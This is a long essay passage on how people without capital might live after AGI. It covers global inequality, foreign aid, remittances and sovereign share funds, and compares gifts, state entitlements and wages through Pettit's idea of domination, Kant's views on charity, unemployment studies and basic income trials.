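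Korinek and Stiglitz warn that countries without capital could become poorer in absolute terms. In their model, the world combines capital K and labour L:

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

A poor country that owns no capital lives by selling labour, so its income falls when wages fall. An invention that shifts work to machines raises α, the share of income that goes to capital. If there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5, world output grows by 7 percent but the wage falls by 11 percent. People in a country that sells clothes to pay for imported food could go hungry. With more than about six units of capital per unit of labour, the same invention would raise the wage, and over time higher profits may lead owners to build that much capital. Scarce land or natural resources could prevent this recovery.

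A government could tax the winners and compensate the losers if both lived in its country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that there is no world government to do the same across countries.

The outlook before AGI is better. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as a rare chance for developing countries to become more prosperous. The report estimates that AI could raise the productivity of jobs there by 16.2 percent, close to the 18.7 percent expected in advanced economies (The National, 2026). These figures are for AI that helps people work, so poor countries might catch up faster for a while and then stop catching up.

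### Profits that belong to foreigners

Robot factories might still come to poor countries for land or sunlight, but foreigners would probably own most of them. Growiec and colleagues include this in their equation for a country's disposable income. The part that comes from physical capital is:

residents' income from capital = (1 − τ)(1 − ζ)rK

Here rK is what the machines in the country earn, ζ is the share that foreigners own, and τ is the tax rate. If the machines earn $100 billion, foreigners own 90 percent and the tax rate is 20 percent, residents keep $8 billion and pay $2 billion in tax.

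In principle, the government could also collect $18 billion from the foreign owners. But a multinational can have its local branch pay a sister company abroad for software and patents until the branch has almost no profit left. Korinek and Stiglitz note that companies can easily manipulate these internal prices. Companies could also move new machines to a country with lower taxes.

If a country has no robots and buys its AI services from abroad, the profits arise where the seller is. The government can tax the purchases, but then its own people pay much of the tax.

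Foreign ownership can make a country look fairer while leaving it poorer. In the equation, a higher ζ lowers inequality among residents, because the profits that go abroad would otherwise have gone to a few rich residents.

Countries with valuable natural resources would do better. Trammell points out that American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. If natural resources kept their 5 percent share of income and these 5.5 billion people owned all of them, the resources would bring in about $11,600 per person once world output was ten times today's. That would cover a $10,000 floor if prices stayed the same. But resources are very unevenly spread, and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

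### Foreign aid

The American proposals for sharing AI wealth would benefit only Americans. Fortune (2026) discusses a sovereign wealth fund that would benefit all Americans, and Prospect reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants other AI companies to join OpenAI in giving shares to a US fund. Senator Sanders's proposed dividend of about $1,000 per American would come to $44 per person if it were shared worldwide. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a "universal" basic income that reached people in every country, but they doubt that governments focused on their own citizens would pay for one.

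Foreign aid is the closest thing today to redistribution between countries. Donor governments gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26 percent of their national income, according to the OECD (2026). After inflation, aid fell 23.1 percent from 2024, the largest annual fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 percent and accounted for three quarters of the drop, the research institute IISD reports.

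The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by a further 6.9 percent in 2026 and will be 0.21 percent of donors' income by 2028. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa is set to fall by 11.6 percent in 2026, after a 26.3 percent fall in 2025. Aid is falling because donors are giving a smaller share of their income, not because they have become poorer. If they kept giving the same share as in 2025, aid would rise by 1.4 percent in 2026.

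If donor countries gave 0.21 percent of their national income, that income would have to grow about 390-fold before aid could pay $10,000 a year to 5.5 billion people. If they gave 0.7 percent, a United Nations target that most of them have never met, it would have to grow about 117-fold. Voters may become more generous when aid costs them so little, but donors made the recent cuts while their incomes were growing.

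Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that rich countries should share the gains partly out of self-interest, because poor countries might otherwise turn against globalisation. That threat would be weaker after AGI, because rich countries would need less of what poor countries sell.

### Gifts that cross borders

Americans now donate about as much to international causes as their government gives in foreign aid, although within the United States taxes raise far more than charity. International causes received about $31 billion of American donations in 2025, while the US government gave $29 billion in aid. The amounts are close mostly because the government cut its aid, which had been more than twice as large the year before.

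A donor who wants to help people abroad doesn't need to persuade voters, and sending money has become cheap. Digital transfers between countries cost on average about 4 percent of the amount sent, compared with around 7 percent for cash services, according to the World Bank's *Cutting the cost of sending money home*. A large charity can spread such costs over many recipients.

Cash gifts have also worked well in large trials. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money through mobile phones, gave more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya about $1,000 each, or about three quarters of a household's usual yearly spending. Economists randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive the money.

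A year and a half later, recipients were spending about an eighth more than similar households in villages without grants. Their neighbours who received nothing were also better off, because recipients spent much of the money locally. Each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50, and prices rose by only about 0.1 percent. Infant mortality fell by nearly half, partly because more women gave birth in hospitals, but it rose most of the way back to its old level after the payments ended.

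A later trial in Kenya compared three ways of paying people. Some villages received about $500 per adult at once, others received roughly the same amount in monthly payments over two years, and a third group was promised monthly payments for 12 years. The lump sum led to more new businesses and higher incomes than the two-year payments. People with the 12-year promise did about as well as those with the lump sum, partly because they pooled their payments in savings clubs. The payments did not reduce how much people worked in total.

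These are strong results for today's economy, but part of the benefit came from businesses that sold to neighbours. After AGI, a family that used its grant to open a bakery might have to compete with bread made by machines. More of the money would leave the village, so each dollar would add less to local incomes. Recipients would then need either regular payments or capital that kept earning. The health benefits should carry over better, if people could still buy food and medical care.

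Ending extreme poverty would cost far less than a $10,000 floor. Some estimates put the cost below $300 billion a year, less than half of what Americans give to charity. In 2025, though, 95 percent of American donations went to other causes. Laine calculates that billionaires could give $500,000 to everyone on Earth, but they would have to care about foreigners far more than most donors do now.

### Working for owners in other countries

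Migrants sent $728.6 billion in wages home to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, more than four times total foreign aid, according to Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). About 220 million people abroad supported 1.1 billion relatives, typically by sending $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year. The total comes to about $660 per relative for the year.

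金融界's *2025年流向中低收入国家移民汇款达7286亿美元，国际农业发展基金报告披露* (2026) reports that migrants sent $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025. Asia and the Pacific received 53 percent of it, and Africa received $124.2 billion, or about $80 per African. In 23 countries, remittances were worth more than a tenth of national output.

Workers in the Gulf states sent $161 billion abroad in 2025 (Pereira, in *GCC remittances hit record $161 billion in 2025, highest globally*). The Gulf shows that a rich minority can employ a great many foreigners. But most of these migrants build, drive or clean for employers who mainly want the job done, so machines would replace them. The human premium might protect nannies, nurses and waiters, a much smaller group.

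Migrants also need visas, and they cannot vote for the governments that decide how many to issue. If each migrant supported five relatives, as today, supporting 5.5 billion people this way would take more than 900 million migrants, four times as many as now. Limits on migration may also speed up automation. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the economist Lant Pritchett's argument that these limits keep wages for unskilled work high in rich countries, which gives inventors more reason to automate that work.

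Tourism brings foreign customers to workers in poor countries. Korinek and Stiglitz think it has been harder to automate than other exports, and suggest that these countries could also attract medical patients and retired people. Such visitors would help Thailand or Kenya more than Chad.

People can work remotely for foreign customers without getting a visa or living somewhere that attracts tourists. A tutor who taught by video for 2,000 hours a year at $5 an hour would earn $10,000. But Korinek and Stiglitz warn that the services that are easiest to outsource, such as call centres, are often also the easiest to automate. The tutor would also have to prove that a human was teaching, and millions of other people could offer the same lessons for less.

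More than 4 billion of the 5.5 billion people have no relative abroad who sends them money. Many of the poorest can't afford to migrate, and those who are old, ill or caring for children often can't work for foreigners.

### Buying shares before AGI

Poor countries could instead become owners. In the interview with Patel, Trammell recommended that they start investing in the world's companies now, through a sovereign wealth fund or by subsidising citizens who buy shares. Patel thought this more promising than retraining workers, since a country with poor schools is unlikely to become the best at teaching people to use AI. Imas pointed out that poor countries sometimes skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking became more common there than in Germany. Trammell would do some investing and some retraining, in case AGI takes a long time.

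In an invented country, the average income is $2,000 a year. The government invests 3 percent of that, or $60 per person, in a global share fund every year for ten years. At a return of 5 percent above inflation, the fund reaches about $755 per person. Then AGI arrives and wages disappear. The table shows how long the fund would have to grow untouched before a yearly payout of 5 percent could replace the lost income.

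| Return after AGI | Years until it pays $2,000 per person | Years until it pays $10,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81 | 114 |
| 20% | 22 | 31 |
| 40% | 12 | 17 |

Trammell expects very high returns if machines can replace most workers, so that even small savings would soon buy a lot. The table supports this, but also shows that people would need another income for at least a decade. In the first year, a 5 percent payout would be $38.

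The $60 could also be spent on other things, such as schools, on which many poor countries spend about 3 percent of national income. If $1,000 can prevent infant deaths in a Kenyan village today, putting that money into foreign shares means giving up the chance to save those infants. Donors could spare poor countries this choice by giving them shares, but those gifts would compete with aid that saves lives now.

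Whether an ordinary index fund would capture the profits from AI depends on who earns them. Imas compared electricity, whose value went mostly to customers rather than electricity companies, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. If AI is like electricity, companies everywhere will use it and a broad fund will share in their gains. This is more likely if free models that anyone can run stay only months behind the best ones. If a few AI companies keep the profits, investors will need shares in those companies.

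Patel doubted that Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or of the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix. Trammell replied that private firms made up only a small part of the value of US companies, and expected the big AI companies to go public soon. Anthropic has since done so, but private investors had already made the gains from its early growth. If Growiec and colleagues are right that nearly all income will eventually come from owning machines, shares in chip and robot makers may matter more than shares in AI software.

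The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a model in which a publicly traded company develops AGI, and people and sovereign wealth funds around the world buy its shares. Foreigners would then own part of the company without any transfer between governments, but they would still depend on its home country to respect their property. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, and a government that no longer feared losing foreign investment could freeze foreign-owned shares in the same way.

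A fund's safety also depends on the government that runs it. The rulers of Equatorial Guinea kept most of their country's oil money, and could have kept dividends too. Giving the shares directly to citizens would make theft harder, but a hungry family would have good reason to sell them before AGI made them valuable.

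## Whether a gift, an entitlement and a wage are equally good to live on

Suppose three people without capital each live on $30,000 a year. Ana gets the money from a wealthy donor, Ben from the state, and Carla from a wealthy family that employs her as a cook. They can buy the same things, but each could lose the income in a different way. The table shows roughly how American law would treat each of them.

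| | Ana's gift | Ben's state payment | Carla's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The donor | Congress, or an official who decides that Ben no longer qualifies | The family |
| On what grounds | Any, or none | Almost any for Congress; only those in the law for an official | Any except those the law forbids, such as race or religion |
| With how much notice | None | Often months for a new law; a hearing before an official cuts off welfare | Usually none |
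| What the recipient can do | Look for another donor | Vote, appeal or sue | Look for another job, or sue over an illegal dismissal |

Even if Ana's donor has promised to support her for life, courts rarely enforce a promise to make gifts unless it is in a binding form, such as a trust. Carla would be a little safer in Britain, where employees get at least a week's notice after a month in the job and, after longer service, can challenge an unfair dismissal.

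In the United States, a person living on an entitlement has more protection against officials than against lawmakers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. But in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), it let the government end the pension of Ephram Nestor, who had paid into Social Security for 19 years, because Congress had voted to cut off anyone deported for past membership of the Communist Party.

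### Depending on someone's goodwill

Even if Ana never loses a dollar, she might still have grounds to complain of what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere at will in the other's choices, even if they never use it. Interfering can mean removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it or making a credible threat. Domination is most serious when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking freely, moving house or choosing whom to associate with.

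In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit recalls the Roman image of a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire people for their political views but chooses not to. The employees can say what they think only because the employer permits it.

Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ana would probably fail it, because she has a good reason to keep quiet if her donor funds a campaign she opposes. Carla fails too if no other family would hire her. Ben passes only if officials have to follow clear rules and voters can remove the lawmakers. A dictator who paid everyone's income would dominate the whole population, and Ben couldn't easily find another state to support him.

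Even in a democracy, conditions on benefits give officials power over the people who need them. The political theorist Robert Taylor warns on the philanthropy blog HistPhil (2019) that this can leave poor people at least as vulnerable as before. Pettit and Frank Lovett, who both theorize domination, therefore prefer an unconditional basic income. In *A Republican Right to a Basic Income?* (2007), Pettit adds that if everyone has a right to the payment, those who live on it don't have to claim it as "a class apart".

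A UBI would also let Carla turn down a bad contract, which is one of Pettit's reasons for wanting the state to support people whose skills technology has made redundant. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) also find, in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, that when transfers allow some people to work less, employers have to offer higher wages and better conditions to attract workers.

Pettit's critic Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is being someone's inferior, which he calls subordination. As Pettit describes this view, people are subordinate only if the difference in power shows up in how the two sides behave or feel. A donor who asked for nothing and disliked having power over Ana might therefore avoid subordinating her. But Kolodny also counts the weaker person's anxiety or gratitude as submission, and Ana would have to be unusually calm to feel neither. On both accounts, she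 would be better off with an income her donor couldn't stop.

### Many donors or many employers

Taylor argues that competition among charities to help people can protect recipients from domination by donors, because someone whom one charity treats badly can go to another. Similarly, if Ana's income came from a hundred donors who each gave her $300 a year, one who took offence and stopped giving would reduce it by only 1 percent.

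This protects Ana only if the donors decide separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes "latent teams", people who have no formal organisation but can count on one another to act together. In its example, a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. No single diner has much power over him, but each knows that the others and the staff would help throw him out.

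In Trammell and Ho's "philanthropic equilibrium", owners punish one another for not giving. Owners who coordinate in this way could also agree to stop giving to people who criticise them.

A charity could collect the money from a hundred donors and pay Ana, so she would not have to deal with each of them. But its director would have much the same power over her as a single donor would.

Having several possible employers protects Carla from any one family, but she still needs to work for one of them. The nineteenth-century labour movement made this complaint about capitalism. One of its journals wrote that "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss", because a few people owned the land and tools.

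A donor can remove the problem by giving Ana capital, as in Laine's example. At a 5 percent return, $600,000 would pay her $30,000 a year, and she would depend on property law instead of the donor's goodwill.

### Kant on receiving charity

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Immanuel Kant wrote that receiving help humbles poor people, because their well-being then depends on someone else's generosity. He thought givers should spare them this by acting as if the help were owed or only a small favour. He also thought nobody could fully repay a benefactor, because the benefactor gave first.

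Recipients have no right to demand charity. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, explain that nobody has a right to compel others to fulfil what Kant calls "duties of love". But Kant didn't think the rich were always giving away what was rightly theirs. In a passage quoted by Cato Unbound's *Kant versus Classical Liberal Justice* (2016), he says the giver "makes restitution for an injustice of which he is quite unconscious". In his view, the gift returns part of what an unjust system has taken from the poor.

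Kant called begging "closely akin to robbery" and thought it showed self-contempt. *What Properly Belongs to Me* (Allais 2014) argues that even these harsh remarks can be read as part of a concern with social justice. Kant held that the state may tax the rich to support people who cannot support themselves, and the recipient of such a payment would owe nobody gratitude for it.

People may disagree about whether owners' fortunes after AGI would be unjust. Someone who happened to own the right shares when machines took over the work would be lucky, but would not necessarily have wronged anyone. Still, such an owner could hardly claim that people without capital would be rich too if they had worked harder.

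State payments can also humiliate people who must prove they are poor to get them. Korinek and Juelfs expect that paying everyone would avoid this stigma. Giving something in return for her money also helps protect Carla from humiliation.

### What work gives besides money

The classic study of life without work was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three quarters of its families lived on unemployment relief. People had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, stopped often and lost track of the time.

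Jahoda later argued that a job provides a daily schedule, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. But the villagers were also very poor, and officials could take away their relief for trivial reasons, as they did to one man who earned a little money playing the harmonica. So it is hard to tell how much of their apathy came from having no work.

Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser later combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, compared with 16 percent of employed people. The gap was larger in countries with weak unemployment protection, so a lack of money and security explains part of it.

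An experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh tested this more directly. Some received weekly cash, some got a job that paid the same amount, and the rest got neither. The job improved well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This strongly suggests that Carla's income could be better for her than Ana's, at least for someone who has little else to do. But people in a rich society would have many more ways to fill a day than refugees in a camp do.

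Unemployment also hurts partly because other people expect adults to work. Researchers in Germany found that long-term unemployed people became happier when they officially retired, although their daily lives changed little. Korinek and Juelfs note that life satisfaction tends to rise after retirement and fall after job loss. They suggest that society could come to see the end of work as a well-earned retirement for everyone, though this might take a generation.

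People may need only a little work to get its benefits. In a study of about 71,000 people in Britain, those who moved from no job to working up to eight hours a week had better mental health, and longer hours brought no clear further gain. If owners of capital wanted only a limited amount of human work, people could share it.

### What happens when people get money without conditions

Recent trials in rich countries show how people respond to a regular income that doesn't require them to work.

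| Trial | Recipients and payment | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month | About six more days of work in a year | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month, and 2,000 others received $50 | One to two fewer hours a week | Less stress at first, but the improvement faded by the second year |
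| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month | No significant change in hours | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health |

The Finnish trial is the most relevant to domination. Its payment replaced a benefit of similar size that officials could stop if someone didn't look for work, so people gained security more than money. However, only a minority answered the survey on well-being, and those who did may have been unusually satisfied.

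Private donors paid for the German trial and much of the American one. The recipients were in Ana's position, except that they had been promised three years of payments. The German results suggest that a gift can make people feel secure if the donor commits to it in advance.

None of these trials shows what happens when work disappears. The recipients could still get jobs, most of their friends had them, and everyone knew the payments would end.

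### When a state should pay people to work

Korinek and Juelfs ask when a government should subsidise jobs instead of giving people money. In their model, people give up leisure to work in return for pay and sometimes enjoyment. As machines produce more, society does best by phasing out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. That might include many people. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 percent of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work.

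Someone who loves cooking can keep doing it for no pay while living on a UBI, so enjoyment alone doesn't justify a subsidy. The best subsidy covers only the benefits that the worker doesn't take into account. In dollars:

subsidy per hour = benefit to others + (worker's true benefit − benefit the worker expects)

Suppose an hour of Carla's cooking is worth $2, and she values an hour of leisure at $10. She expects $5 worth of enjoyment from the work but would get $7 worth, because she underestimates how much she would miss the company. Her job is also worth $4 to her neighbours, perhaps because it makes the town more stable. Without a subsidy, she compares $7 of pay and enjoyment with $10 of leisure and stays at home. The total value of her working is $13, so she should work, and a subsidy of $6 gets her to do so.

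If the benefit to her neighbours were only 50 cents, the total would be $9.50. The right subsidy would then be $2.50, and she would still choose to stay at home.

The subsidy would have to rise as people got richer, because each extra dollar would mean less to them. In a simple version of the model, people with ten times as much to spend would need $10 to get the benefit that $1 gives them now, so Carla's subsidy would rise to $60 an hour for the same cooking.

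Apart from pay, the effects of work are hard to measure, and some could be harmful. Working people crowd the roads and compete for status, and some wrongly believe that a job makes them happier than time with their family would. Korinek and Juelfs accept that a state might support jobs during the transition, but they expect better ways to provide company and purpose to emerge eventually. Clubs, for instance, can provide both without requiring people to do work that a machine does better.

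### Jobs created out of kindness

Owners might also hire people mainly out of a wish to support them. Suppose the family pays Carla $30,000 but would pay only $20,000 for her cooking if it didn't care about her. The other $10,000 is a gift. If she quit, the family would lose cooking worth $20,000 and save $30,000, so threatening to quit would give her no bargaining power. If her cooking were worth $40,000 to the family, the threat could help her get a raise.

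A job of this kind can still give Carla a schedule, company and something to do. Whether it gives her status and purpose depends more on whether she thinks the work is useful. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, people were paid less for each successive Lego figure they built. They built an average of 10.6 figures when the experimenters set the finished ones aside, but only 7.2 when the experimenters took them apart in front of the builders.

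Kant's advice to treat help as something owed could lead the family to pretend they need Carla's work. This could spare her pride, but she might then spend years on work that nobody wanted. She would probably feel more humiliated when she found out than if she had received the money openly.

Evidence from Marienthal, an old mill village in Austria, suggests that jobs created to help people can still be good for them. In 2020, Austria's employment service began guaranteeing a job to long-term unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 participants to start early or late. Those who started early had more income and security, more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense that others valued them. Their physical health didn't change.

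The jobs included gardening, carpentry and renovation, which produced things people could use. A state would find it harder to create useful jobs after AGI if machines did all such work better. It might do best with jobs where the human premium is large, such as keeping lonely people company. Jobs created out of kindness to the workers would then be closer to jobs that are needed, because the people receiving the help would want it from a person.

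### Being rich and permanently behind

Even a secure income may leave people permanently far poorer than those who own capital. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander doesn't find this very troubling if everyone has plenty. He expects land on Earth and objects from before AGI to stay scarce, but unequal ownership of these prestige goods doesn't sound "particularly malign" to him. Rich and poor people might also live on different planets, or in virtual worlds, and hardly ever meet.

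Growth doesn't make these goods easier to get. If everyone spends the same fraction of their income on beachfront land, then:

share of the beach = own income / total income

At a hundred times today's output, average income is $1.6 million, so Ben's $30,000 buys less than a fiftieth of the average share. His share stays the same if everyone's income doubles, but falls by about half if everyone's doubles except his. The same applies to anything whose supply cannot grow, such as original paintings, places at the most sought-after school or the time of a particular singer. Political influence is similar when donors try to outspend one another.

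Longer life may also depend on relative wealth. The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*. In the epilogue, people can trade their claims on space for assets on Earth, and the wealthy end up controlling most of the planet.

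Critics reply that galaxies are more than luxury goods, because keeping a person alive or running a simulated mind takes energy. If medicine ends ageing, the energy someone owns may eventually limit how long they can live, so a person with a thousandth of another's resources might live a thousandth as long.

The poorer person could still live for a very long time. In one second, the sun gives off enough energy to power a human body for about 10^17 years, millions of times the age of the universe. The objection therefore matters most to people who value those distant years almost as much as the next few. Owners could also use up their energy faster by running larger minds or many copies of themselves.

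Unequal lifespans are a more immediate concern if treatments for ageing are expensive at first. In the United States, the richest 1 percent of men already live about 15 years longer than the poorest 1 percent, although part of that gap exists because illness makes people poor. Someone who dies a year before a cure becomes affordable loses all the years it would have added to their life. A public health service could prevent this without making incomes equal.

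One proposal for preventing permanent inequality in space is to give everyone a share they can't sell, as Growiec and colleagues recommend for UBC. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, which let a few buyers gain control of the companies. Governments could also leave most of space unclaimed for later generations to divide.

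Alexander's separate planets would deal with Kolodny's objection to inequality better than with Pettit's. Kolodny thinks people can be subordinate only to those they have real relationships with, so the poor wouldn't be subordinate to rich people they never dealt with. On Pettit's view, though, the rich would still dominate everyone on the poor planet if they could cut off its energy.
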